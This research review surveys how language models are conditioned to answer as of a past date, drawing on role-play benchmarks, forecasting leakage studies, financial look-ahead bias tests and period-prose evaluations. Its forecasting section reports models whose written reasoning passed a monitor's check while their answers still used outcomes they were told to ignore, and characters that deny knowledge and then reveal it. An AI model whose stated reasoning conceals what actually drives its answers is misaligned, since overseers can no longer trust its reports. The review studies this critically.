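The research-paper task is the most relevant to safety researchers who want to place a model before modern AI. All its items concern computer science, and some of the leaked papers are well-known AI work. With a cutoff of July 2018, a model listed the paper on BERT, an influential language model that became public that October, then reported no leakage when it checked its answer. With a cutoff of July 2016, GPT-4o listed YOLO9000, an object-detection system from that December.

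The high leakage may come mostly from the task rather than from AI as a subject. The task requires dates accurate to the month, and a famous paper is an obvious choice for a list of notable papers. Comparing these results with lists of papers from another field would help separate the effect of the task from that of the subject.

Gao and colleagues also included AI, with items on "deepfake" and NVIDIA, and technology is one of the largest categories in their Factual set. They give no separate scores for these items. None of the tests measures whether a model can describe AI research as people saw it before a later breakthrough.

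### Characters who know their own future

A prompt can set a date without naming one by giving the model the role of a character at a certain point in life, who should not know what comes next. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels. Each question comes with a point in the story, and the prompt includes an instruction that the character must not mention anything later. For example, Harry Potter in his first year at school should not know the name of his future wife.

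GPT-4 Turbo judged models' answers to 600 of the questions. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 46% of questions about the character's future, but to 90% of questions about past scenes in which the character took part. It could therefore recall the stories well, but it often revealed events that the character should not yet know about.

Ahn and colleagues then had the same model work out where in the books the event occurs, as a separate step before answering. If the event came after the character's point in the story, they added a warning to the prompt for the final answer. GPT-4o's score on questions about the future rose to 94.5%, while its score on past scenes fell to 83%. The model could usually put the events in order, but it did not reliably do so when it also had to answer in character.

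The prompt in *TIMECHARA* states the limit, but in *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models that had to infer it. They had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked who was US president in years ranging from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after. The prompt named the character and told the model to play the role, but did not mention the character's death or what the character could know.

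When asked about the period after their character's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano each declined less than 3% of the time. Some refusals also included an answer. In one response, Marie Curie claimed not to know the 46th US president, then asked her husband and reported that it was Joe Biden.

These low rates do not show that the models disobeyed. A user who wants to talk to Marie Curie about current politics would be happy with an answer, and Bai and colleagues accept that the right behaviour is debatable. But the models did not follow either policy perfectly. They answered every question correctly without a role, but when given one, their accuracy on the questions they answered fell by about 8 points for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly for Claude.

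To look for the cause, Bai and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the models' internal activity. A probe could tell whether the character was dead or alive about 85% of the time when Llama was playing a role, and nearly every time when it wasn't. Probes were also less accurate for years close to the death. This fits the behaviour of Llama and Claude, whose refusals increased gradually instead of starting in the year of death.

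Another probe estimated the year in question, and its typical error for Llama rose from 2.6 years without a role to 10.8 years with one. Bai and colleagues conclude that playing a role shifts the model's internal representation of time, which would explain the errors about presidents. This is plausible, but a probe only detects information in a model, and the model may not use it.

The drop was larger for yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a given year. Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% without a role to 38.6% with one, and Gemma's fell from 93.0% to 81.8%. Part of this could be good role-play. A character who died before the work appeared may answer "no" because they have never heard of it, but that answer would be marked wrong.

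A stricter prompt gave the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year in the question. With this prompt, refusals of questions about years after the death rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma. Accuracy on the questions they still answered fell by a further 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma.

### Newer models in old roles

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested newer models on a related task. They asked models playing 20 historical characters about 30 modern concepts, in two separate conversations. For example, in one conversation Shakespeare has to say whether he knows what a smartphone is, and the correct answer is "no". In the other, he has to choose from five options what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies, and the correct option is "I cannot answer that question".

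Han and colleagues measured how often a model denied knowing the concept in the first conversation but chose another option in the second. GPT-4o did this for 65.0% of the items, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If these results carry over to other tests, the figures for GPT-4o make current models look worse than they are.

The newer models did much worse on questions about specific people and characters from later times. In one, Shakespeare is asked who taught chess to Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*. On these questions, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person and then answered anyway 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o and 55.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

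The two models also made different kinds of errors. After denying that it knew the person, GPT-5.5 chose the true answer 519 times, revealing real knowledge from after the date at which it was told to stop. GPT-4o chose the true answer only 60 times after such a denial and mostly picked false options.

Han and colleagues suggest that facts about a particular person are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The low rates on smartphones may also be partly because Shakespeare had no smartphone habits for a model to leak, whereas the question about Beth Harmon has a true answer.

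### Why denying everything must not pass

A model can avoid explicit leakage by claiming to know nothing. In *CHARM*, every correct answer about modern concepts is "no" or a refusal, so a model that denied everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5.5 clearly does not deny everything, because it answered most questions about later people. But the test does not measure whether it would also deny things that its character should know. The 20 historical characters include Rocky Balboa, a boxer from films set in the 1970s and later, who might know some of the modern concepts.

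The test should also include questions about things people knew at the date. For March 1995, a researcher could ask about Google, which did not exist yet, and the web browser Netscape Navigator, released in December 1994. A model that denies any knowledge of either has not kept to the date. Both kinds of question should be similar in form and cover things close to the date, because a model could easily accept the Second World War and reject smartphones even with little information about 1995.

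Both kinds can go into one number. Let R be the share of earlier things that the model gets right, and L the share of later things that it reveals. A simple score is

R − L

The score is 0 both for a model that denies everything (R = 0, L = 0) and for one that ignores the date and answers every question correctly (R = 1, L = 1). A model scores 1 only if it answers all the earlier questions correctly and reveals nothing from after the date.

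In *TIMECHARA*, GPT-4o had R = 0.90 on past scenes and L = 0.54 on the future, a difference of 0.36. With the added steps, R fell to 0.83 and L fell to 0.055, so the difference rose to about 0.78. The added steps therefore helped even after allowing for the extra denials.

The tests differ in how well they guard against blanket denial.

| Test | Check against blanket denial | Result of denying everything |
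|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | None described | Passes many items |
| Liu and colleagues, dates of events | None | Passes every item |
| Liu and colleagues, other three tasks | Separate measure of quality | No leakage, but poor quality |
| Khodja and colleagues | Correct dates for every fact | Gains nothing |
| Ahn and colleagues | Questions about the character's past | Fails those questions |
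| Bai and colleagues | Questions about years before the death | Fails those questions |
| Han and colleagues | None | Passes every item |

Measuring quality is a weaker check than asking questions with known answers, because the result depends on what counts as good. For research papers, Liu and colleagues checked whether anyone had cited the paper in the same calendar year. This measure favours papers that quickly became famous, and a model may also know those papers best from later text.

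The same check matters for methods that do not rely on prompts. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) steers a model towards an era by changing its internal activity, and reports both how much later knowledge leaks through and how much knowledge of the era remains. For the older eras it tested, steering kept leakage low and the model retained most of its knowledge of the period.

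## Forecasts that reveal knowledge a model was told to ignore

A forecast is often a single probability, so it may contain no later fact, and evidence of leakage then has to come from its accuracy. Suppose a model forecasts two sets of equally difficult events. The
first set has outcomes that were in its training data, which it is told to ignore, and the second happened after its training data ended. If the model can follow the instruction, it should be equally accurate on both sets. If it is more accurate on the first, later knowledge is shaping its forecasts, even when its answers don't mention any.

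### Half the advantage remained

Li and colleagues made this comparison with nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after the latest. The prompt set a cutoff of January 1, 2023, before any of the questions resolved. Each model answered each question three times, and Li and colleagues averaged the three forecasts.

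They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Let K be the average score on known outcomes with no cutoff in the prompt, I the score on the same questions with the instruction to ignore later knowledge, and U the score on unseen outcomes. The fraction of the gap that the instruction closes is

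F = (I − K) / (U − K)

F is 100% if the instruction makes the model forecast known outcomes as poorly as unseen ones, and 0% if it changes nothing. Across the nine models, F was 48%, so 52% of the advantage on known outcomes remained.

The study's introductory diagram gives scores of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.26, so F = 0.02 / 0.15, or about 13%. These scores are illustrative, not averages, and they make the instruction look much weaker than it was.

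The instruction to ignore what they knew closed 91% of the models' gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply gaps of about 0.11 and 0.17 before the instruction, so the models had a clear advantage on past business questions too. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and other heavily reported events is harder to suppress because models encode it more deeply. A model placed in 2015 will probably show more hindsight about elections than about company results.

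### Clean reasoning can hide leakage

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering, to see whether this helped them keep to the date. When the prompt stated no cutoff, written reasoning made forecasts of known outcomes worse and forecasts of unseen outcomes better. Li and colleagues infer that a model asked for an immediate answer tends to retrieve the outcome from memory, and that reasoning first interferes with this. When the prompt stated the cutoff, written reasoning changed the scores only slightly.

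They then had GPT-4o check the reasoning about known outcomes for references to anything nobody could have known by the stated cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the texts from the three reasoning models and 98.2% of those from the other six. People who checked a sample of 36 texts agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of them.

The models still forecast known outcomes better than unseen ones. When they answered directly under the stated cutoff, the gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. With written reasoning, it was 0.097 and 0.067. A reader who checked only the written reasoning would have missed most of this leakage.

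Some forecasting projects include such a check. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a second model to scan the reasoning for events that nobody could have known about at the forecast date. This supplements a stronger safeguard, which is to use questions from after the models' advertised cutoffs. The scan can raise false alarms, as when one classifier flagged a general remark about June weather as knowledge from after the forecast date.

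Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers as well as reasoning that appears to follow instructions, and so teaches models to produce reasoning that leads to an answer they have already learned. They did not test this explanation. The comparison included only three reasoning models, so their larger gap in forecasting may instead reflect what those particular models memorized. Reasoning models also did better than other models on Gao and colleagues' consequence questions, so they are not worse at every task with a stated cutoff.

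### How a partial memory improves a forecast

A model need not recall an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast H and the outcome Y:

P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

The weight w runs from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete recall. Leakage multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, so the Brier score falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)² × (H − Y)². Moving the forecast halfway towards the true outcome therefore cuts the Brier score by 75%.

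In the earlier example of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, the model answered 4% after suggesting 10 to 20%, and no ceasefire happened. If 15% was the honest forecast, w was about 0.73 and the score fell from 0.0225 to 0.0016. The drop is small because the outcome was unsurprising. If there had been a ceasefire, the same w would have cut the score by about 0.67. Leakage therefore distorts a test most on the questions where an honest forecast would have been most wrong.

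Zhang and Stadie checked this account by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement fairly well but overstated it on the hardest questions.

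### Whether the later questions were harder

People on Metaculus found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why the models did worse on the later set. The human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues compare these with model averages of 0.11 and 0.24. However, the 0.11 appears to be the score without the instruction, since the gaps between the two sets were only about half as large with it.

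They also compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. The difficulty of the questions therefore cannot explain DeepSeek's better score. DeepSeek also does not seem to be the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 on unseen questions, against 0.21 for GPT-5.1.

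Comparing two models does not settle the matter, however, because they differ in much more than their cutoffs, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error. They also list DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so it is unclear how many of the outcomes were in its training data. DeepSeek was also trained on news from late 2024, so it may have inferred some outcomes from the events that led up to them. Recalling the outcomes or inferring them from that news would violate a cutoff of January 2023, but the comparison cannot show which DeepSeek did.

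A model's background knowledge goes stale after its cutoff, whereas human forecasters can read the latest news on any date. The humans' equal scores therefore do not rule out staleness as the cause of the models' gap. To test how large the effect can be, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models, each only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so that it could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by up to 0.061. That is almost as large as the gap Li and colleagues found for non-reasoning models.

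Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of such scores can distinguish memory from fresher background knowledge without an outside reference. Their objection also applies to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), which inferred leakage in Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 from a decline in trading performance between periods.

One possible reference point is the knowledge cutoff itself. Background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there suggests leakage. Li and colleagues found such drops. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. This is better evidence of leakage than the overall gap, although it is hard to tell a sudden drop from a steep decline using quarterly averages.

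Zhang and Stadie found one clear drop among newer models. GPT-5.5 lost 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. They found no significant leakage in five models whose simple before-and-after gaps looked suspicious. But these tests could miss effects below about 0.05 to 0.1, a range that includes the gaps found by Li and colleagues. The tests also measured leakage in forecasts of past events generally, rather than the effect of telling a model to ignore what it knows about the outcomes.

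The gap in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* may also understate the problem. On the unseen questions, the models had no knowledge of the outcomes, but they still had knowledge of 2023 and 2024, which the prompt told them to ignore. When asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, a Gemini model cited a report from November 2024. If such knowledge improved the forecasts of unseen outcomes, a model whose knowledge ended in January 2023 would have done worse, and the gap would have been larger.

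### Outcomes that nobody could have predicted

Economists use the term look-ahead bias when a test of past forecasts lets in information from after the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it by splitting an outcome into two parts:

Y = μ + ε

Here μ is the best prediction from the information available at the time, and ε is the part nobody could have predicted. A forecast has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with ε. To apply this definition, they looked for cases where μ was negligible, which avoids comparing an easier period with a harder one.

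In one test, Llama 2 70B received the opening remarks from 1,000 company earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, held between September and November 2019. The prompt asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without that instruction it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction reduced the rate by a little under half.

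Other answers may have contained hindsight without naming the disease. The model mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 2.2% of its answers when it predicted risks for 2019 from calls made in 2018, and in 8.0% when it predicted risks for 2020. An analyst in 2019 could have mentioned a pandemic, so no single answer proves leakage, but the increase makes leakage likely.

Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. They gave the base version of the same model biographies of the two leading candidates and told it to use only information from before election day. In races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, it picked the winner 70 to 80% of the time. If such close races are nearly coin tosses, and the biographies did not reveal the winner, the model must have used its knowledge of the result.

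These tests can detect leakage but can't rule it out. Llama 2 is also old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### Economic data that GPT-4o has memorised

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) first measured how much a model had memorized, then tested whether it could ignore that information. GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023, gave monthly US unemployment rates since 1990 with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. Shown undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines published after its cutoff, accuracy fell to 29% for the year and 8% for the day.

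They then told GPT-4o to use nothing from after December 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter up to 2023. The table shows how often it declined to answer for quarters after 2010 and, when it did answer, how often its answer was on the correct side of 2.5% growth.

| Location of the instruction | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1 of 51 | 98% |
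| User's message only | 32 of 50 | 67% |
| Both | 38 of 51 | 69% |

Lopez-Lira and colleagues emphasise the 98%, which is no worse than the model's accuracy for quarters before 2011. When the instruction was in the user's message, however, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, and the answers it did give were much less accurate, although the 69% is based on only 13 of them. The instruction clearly had an effect in these cases, but a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a forecast.

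A similar instruction had much less effect on estimates of share prices. The user's message asked GPT-4o for the level of the S&P 500 index on a given day and told it not to use any knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction and about 17% for days after its real cutoff. The level it was told to ignore came only one day after the stated date, and Liu and colleagues also found more leakage for events close to the date.

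Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even if a model followed an instruction to ignore what it knows about later events, this would prove nothing about its forecasting ability. A correct prediction may come from good reasoning or from remembering the outcome, while a bad one may come from ignoring the outcome or from playing the part of a worse forecaster. Nobody can tell from the answers alone what the same model would have predicted if its training had stopped at the stated date.

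The argument holds when the answers are the only evidence, but researchers can add other evidence or assumptions. Sarkar and Vafa assume that some outcomes are unpredictable. Zhang and Stadie use a known cutoff or a comparison model that cannot have seen the outcomes. The strength of their conclusions depends on how reliable these additions are.

Another approach is to measure recall separately, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) do in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. In their example, a model read the news from July 28, 2020 that the camera company Kodak would receive a loan to make drug ingredients. It rated the news as good for the share price with complete confidence, and the price rose 318% the next day. To measure recall, the researchers ask the model about the same company and date without giving it any news. If forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger, memory is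 probably contributing to them.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers who cannot rely on a model to ignore an outcome can try to hide what the question is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It identified 66% of calls from large companies and 31% from small ones. Given a passage about retail sales, delayed shipments and design centers, it correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year.

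Companies are harder to identify from shorter texts. Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o correctly named the company 7.5% of the time for the largest companies, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. But masking also removes details that make a headline useful for forecasting. "A company reported weak demand" could describe almost any company, but adding smartphones, China and late 2018 would point to Apple.

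Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried replacing each headline with one general sentence about its likely economic effect, and then masking that sentence. GPT-4o correctly predicted the direction of seven large technology companies' share prices 51 to 58% of the time. It still identified Apple from 46% of the sentences about that company, but Nvidia from fewer than 1% of those about Nvidia. Part of the Apple figure may reflect a tendency to guess Apple, because the figure was still 39% for news from after the model's cutoff.

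Masking also works poorly for temporal conditioning, because a historian who wants text from March 1995 needs the date and details that masking would hide.

### Remembering the past with later corrections

A model placed in the past can also describe that time using information published later. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and later revise it, sometimes by a lot. A forecaster in 1995 had only the first estimate. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, examines which version Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalls.

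When asked for the first estimate, Claude gave answers for 1980 to 2019 that best matched a blend of about 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. Suppose an agency first reported growth of 2% and later corrected it to 4%. This blend would give about 2.7%, which the agency never published. The prompt let Claude use everything it knew, so the blending was a memory error rather than a failure to follow instructions.

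Another prompt forbade the use of later data. To test whether Claude obeyed, Crane and colleagues calculated the error in its estimate for each quarter and the surprise in the following one:

εₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁

Here y is the published first estimate, ŷ is Claude's answer, and s is what professional forecasters expected for the next quarter. Nobody could have known the surprise ω in advance, so it should be unrelated to the error ε.

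After adjusting for recent growth and the professionals' expectations, Crane and colleagues found that a surprise of one percentage point was associated with an answer for the previous quarter that was about 0.16 points higher. The data covered 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. They found no relationship without these adjustments, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. The evidence also depends on the assumption that the professionals had used nearly all the information available to them.

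Their forecasting test also suggests leakage. Claude's predictions of growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production were only modestly worse when it was told to ignore the outcome than when it was allowed to recall it. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the professionals', and often somewhat better. Crane and colleagues do not treat this accuracy as proof of leakage, because a language model might be a good forecaster. They consider an error that follows later events to be stronger evidence.

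Claude's memory of publication dates was also imprecise. For a typical past date, there was a good chance it believed some major statistic had already been published when it had not. Even a model that tried to use only what was known on a date in March 1995 could therefore mistakenly use figures published in April.

### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, test newer models by comparing their forecasts under two prompts rather than by measuring forecast accuracy. Both prompts give the same economic figures and the same instruction to ignore everything after a stated cutoff. They differ only in the date of the forecast, which is the real date of the figures in one and a date far beyond the model's release in the other. If the model relies only on the figures and on what it knew before the cutoff, its forecasts should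 follow the same distribution in both cases.

In one prompt, the cutoff is May 15, 2002 and "today" is May 15, 2005. The model receives the current interest rate of 3.0%, along with growth and inflation, and has to predict the rate a year later. Kimi-K2 Instruct answered 5.0%, which was the actual rate on May 15, 2006. Its explanation cited only the interest-rate rises of the 1990s and stated that it used nothing from after May 2002. This single answer could have come from sound reasoning, so the test compares many answers under both dates.

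None of the modern models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed. This is good evidence that the stated date affected the forecasts despite the instruction, but recall of the outcome is only one possible cause. An honest forecaster whose knowledge ends in 2002 might reasonably be less sure about interest rates decades later than about those in 2006, even when given the same figures. Eliseev and Seleznev also warn that passing would not prove a model free of bias.

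### Later training does not always improve a forecast

Training on later data can also make a model's forecasts of the past worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict share returns from earlier returns, comparing versions of the same models trained on data up to different years. With US training data, versions trained past the forecast date made larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market.

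A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let e be the error of the forecast from the version trained only on earlier data, and d the change that later training makes to that forecast. The new squared error is

(e − d)² = e² − 2ed + d²

The forecast improves only if 2ed is larger than d², so the change has to be in the right direction and not too large. In these models, the changes were substantial but matched the original errors too weakly.

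These models read only numbers, so the result does not directly apply to models that have read news about the outcomes. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports evidence of a benefit for language models. It describes twelve small models, each trained from scratch on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. When models predicted share returns from news headlines, those whose training covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage.

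Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead weakened the influence of memorised outcomes while a model generated its answer. This reduced apparent trading returns in the training period by 67% on average in the most affected of five models. For the three larger models, results in 2025, after the training period, stayed close to their original level. Much of the apparent skill in the earlier years probably came from memory.

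Chen and colleagues do not conclude that later training is harmless. A forecast that draws on later data does not represent what was possible at the time, even if it is less accurate than a forecast made without that data. Poor accuracy therefore cannot show that a model used only information available by a past date.

Many forecasting benchmarks avoid the problem by using events that have not happened yet. *OracleProto* (2026) cites as examples ForecastBench and FutureX, which both continually collect new questions. Using questions from after a model's published cutoff is quicker, but the model's knowledge may not end on that date, and where it ends can vary by topic.

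## Comparing dated output with authentic documents of the period

Researchers compare a model's imitation of period writing, such as a passage from a 1913 book, with real documents of the period because, unlike a forecast, it can't be checked against what happened. In an early test, GPT-4o wrote modern prose whatever date it received. By late 2026, the best models could match the style of a requested decade, although a trained detector could still usually distinguish their prose from authentic writing.

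### GPT-4o's attempt at 1913

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. The system prompt stated the book's year, as in the earlier example about film projection. The model received a single period passage in one version and twenty in another.

People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a second model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate publication dates. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. In the film-projection example, GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized" photography and referred to "wildlife and candid human photography".

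To measure the difference, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions. Let P(d) be the share of real passages that the dating model assigns to date d, Q(d) the share of GPT-4o's continuations, and M(d) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(d) log₂(P(d) / M(d)) + ½ Σ Q(d) log₂(Q(d) / M(d))

In this form, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible periods and the dating model places 90% of real passages in the earlier one. The divergence is about 0.30 if it places 30% of a language model's continuations there, and about 0.006 if it places 84% there. The paper doesn't specify the base of its logarithms, so the example gives only a rough sense of scale for the actual results.

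| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one period passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty period passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

The researchers trained GPT-1914, a small model, only on books from 1880 to 1914. It writes less coherently than GPT-4o but sounds much more like the period. For the last row, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on about 2,000 passages paired with their real continuations. Fine-tuning worked where the date and the examples in the prompt had not. Adding nineteen more examples to the prompt brought GPT-4o no closer to 1913.

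A divergence of 0.002 means that the dating model gave similar dates to the fine-tuned model's text and to real text. The dating model probably relies on coarse features of style, so a human reader might still notice something wrong.

### What expert readers noticed

For a harder test, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens selected 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace and beriberi. For each passage, they wrote a short question that it could answer. They then fine-tuned five versions of GPT-4o-mini, each trained on four fifths of the question-passage pairs and tested on the rest.

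Three experts each read 120 answers and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned versions. The experts found the task difficult because they often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be for the period. They agreed 79% of the time, but they called about two thirds of the answers plausible, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 56% of the time. The set included no real passages from the period, so nobody knows whether 80% is close to what an author from 1914 would have scored.

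In a second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, one of them authentic, and tried to pick it out.

| Source | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

If the experts had guessed, they would have chosen each source about 25% of the time. They did clearly better than that, but still chose a machine's answer 44% of the time, usually the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning used only about 200 passages and cost $29.50. It improved the model's answers but did not make them as convincing as real ones.

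The 64% for GPT-4o is probably too high, because the experts did not have to mark down "not yet known" disclaimers, which appeared in up to 20% of outputs, depending on the model. These disclaimers fit the idea that an instruction-tuned model tends to write about a past year from the perspective of the present.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require training a model on period text from the start.

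### How *Chronologic* scores an answer

In September 2026 the same three researchers and four colleagues published results for much newer models in *Chronologic*. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team rejected famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised, and searched for less common perspectives, such as books by women and English-language books published in Bombay and Tokyo. As a check, they blanked out 60 obscure names in passages from 16 of the books and asked four models to fill them in. None of the models got any of the names right.

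The questions fall into three groups. In 359 "cloze" questions, the model supplies a missing phrase, clause or opening sentence. In 273 generation questions, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge, inference and the ability to recognise that nobody could have answered a question at the time. The metadata frame for a factual question may be little more than "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". For a generation question, it usually also describes the book and its author.

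**Substance.** For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge compares the model's answer with the real one, without knowing which is which. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the answer passes if it is at least as good as the real one. This would be too crude for the other 346 questions, which include all the generation questions, because an answer can be partly right. There, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with several reference answers, some real and some wrong. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the system that ranks chess players, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer:

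P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The score depends on how far an answer's strength falls below the average strength of the real answers. If Δ is the difference between them,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bΔ)))

The team estimated b from the data but chose a so that an answer as strong as the average real one scores 0.9. Without this choice, such an answer would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. A generation score of 71 should therefore be compared with 90, not 100, and the size of the remaining gap depends partly on the chosen scale.

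One question is what a US Army engineer in 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The two real answers have an average strength of 2.87. GPT-4o's answer, which predicted that both kinds of gun would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further", had a strength of −1.65 and scored 0.16. The judge gives no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues suspect that this phrase counted against the answer, because the judge's instructions warn against too much confidence that rifled guns would win. The answer names no later event, so the phrase may be implicit leakage in prose, like the hindsight that Li and colleagues found in forecasts.

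**Date.** A new dating model estimates when each answer was written. Since it also makes mistakes about real text, its error on each answer is ranked against its errors on real passages of similar date and length. If a model's style were perfect, its ranks would be spread evenly. Let W be the distance between the actual ranks and an even spread, and W₀ the average distance for samples of real text. The score is

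date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

so a model whose ranks are no more uneven than those of real text gets 100.

The human authenticity score uses another classifier, which distinguishes real period text from AI imitations and was right 88% of the time on text it had not seen in training. The score again compares a model's answers with real passages. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

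### From 79 years off to four

The first three columns below score substance, and a positive number of years means that the prose sounded too modern.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
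| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

On average, GPT-4o sounded 79 years too modern and GPT-6 Astra only four. GPT-4o did badly in both studies, which suggests that the improvement comes from newer models rather than an easier test. The 2025 finding that a prompt cannot move a model's style to an earlier period no longer holds for the best models.

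The substance of the answers improved too. The team estimates that a human reader's chance of preferring the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points for each 10-point difference in generation scores. At that rate, a reader would prefer GPT-6 Astra's answer to GPT-4o's about 73% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra is no better than GPT-5.6 at generation, and both score almost 20 points below real text.

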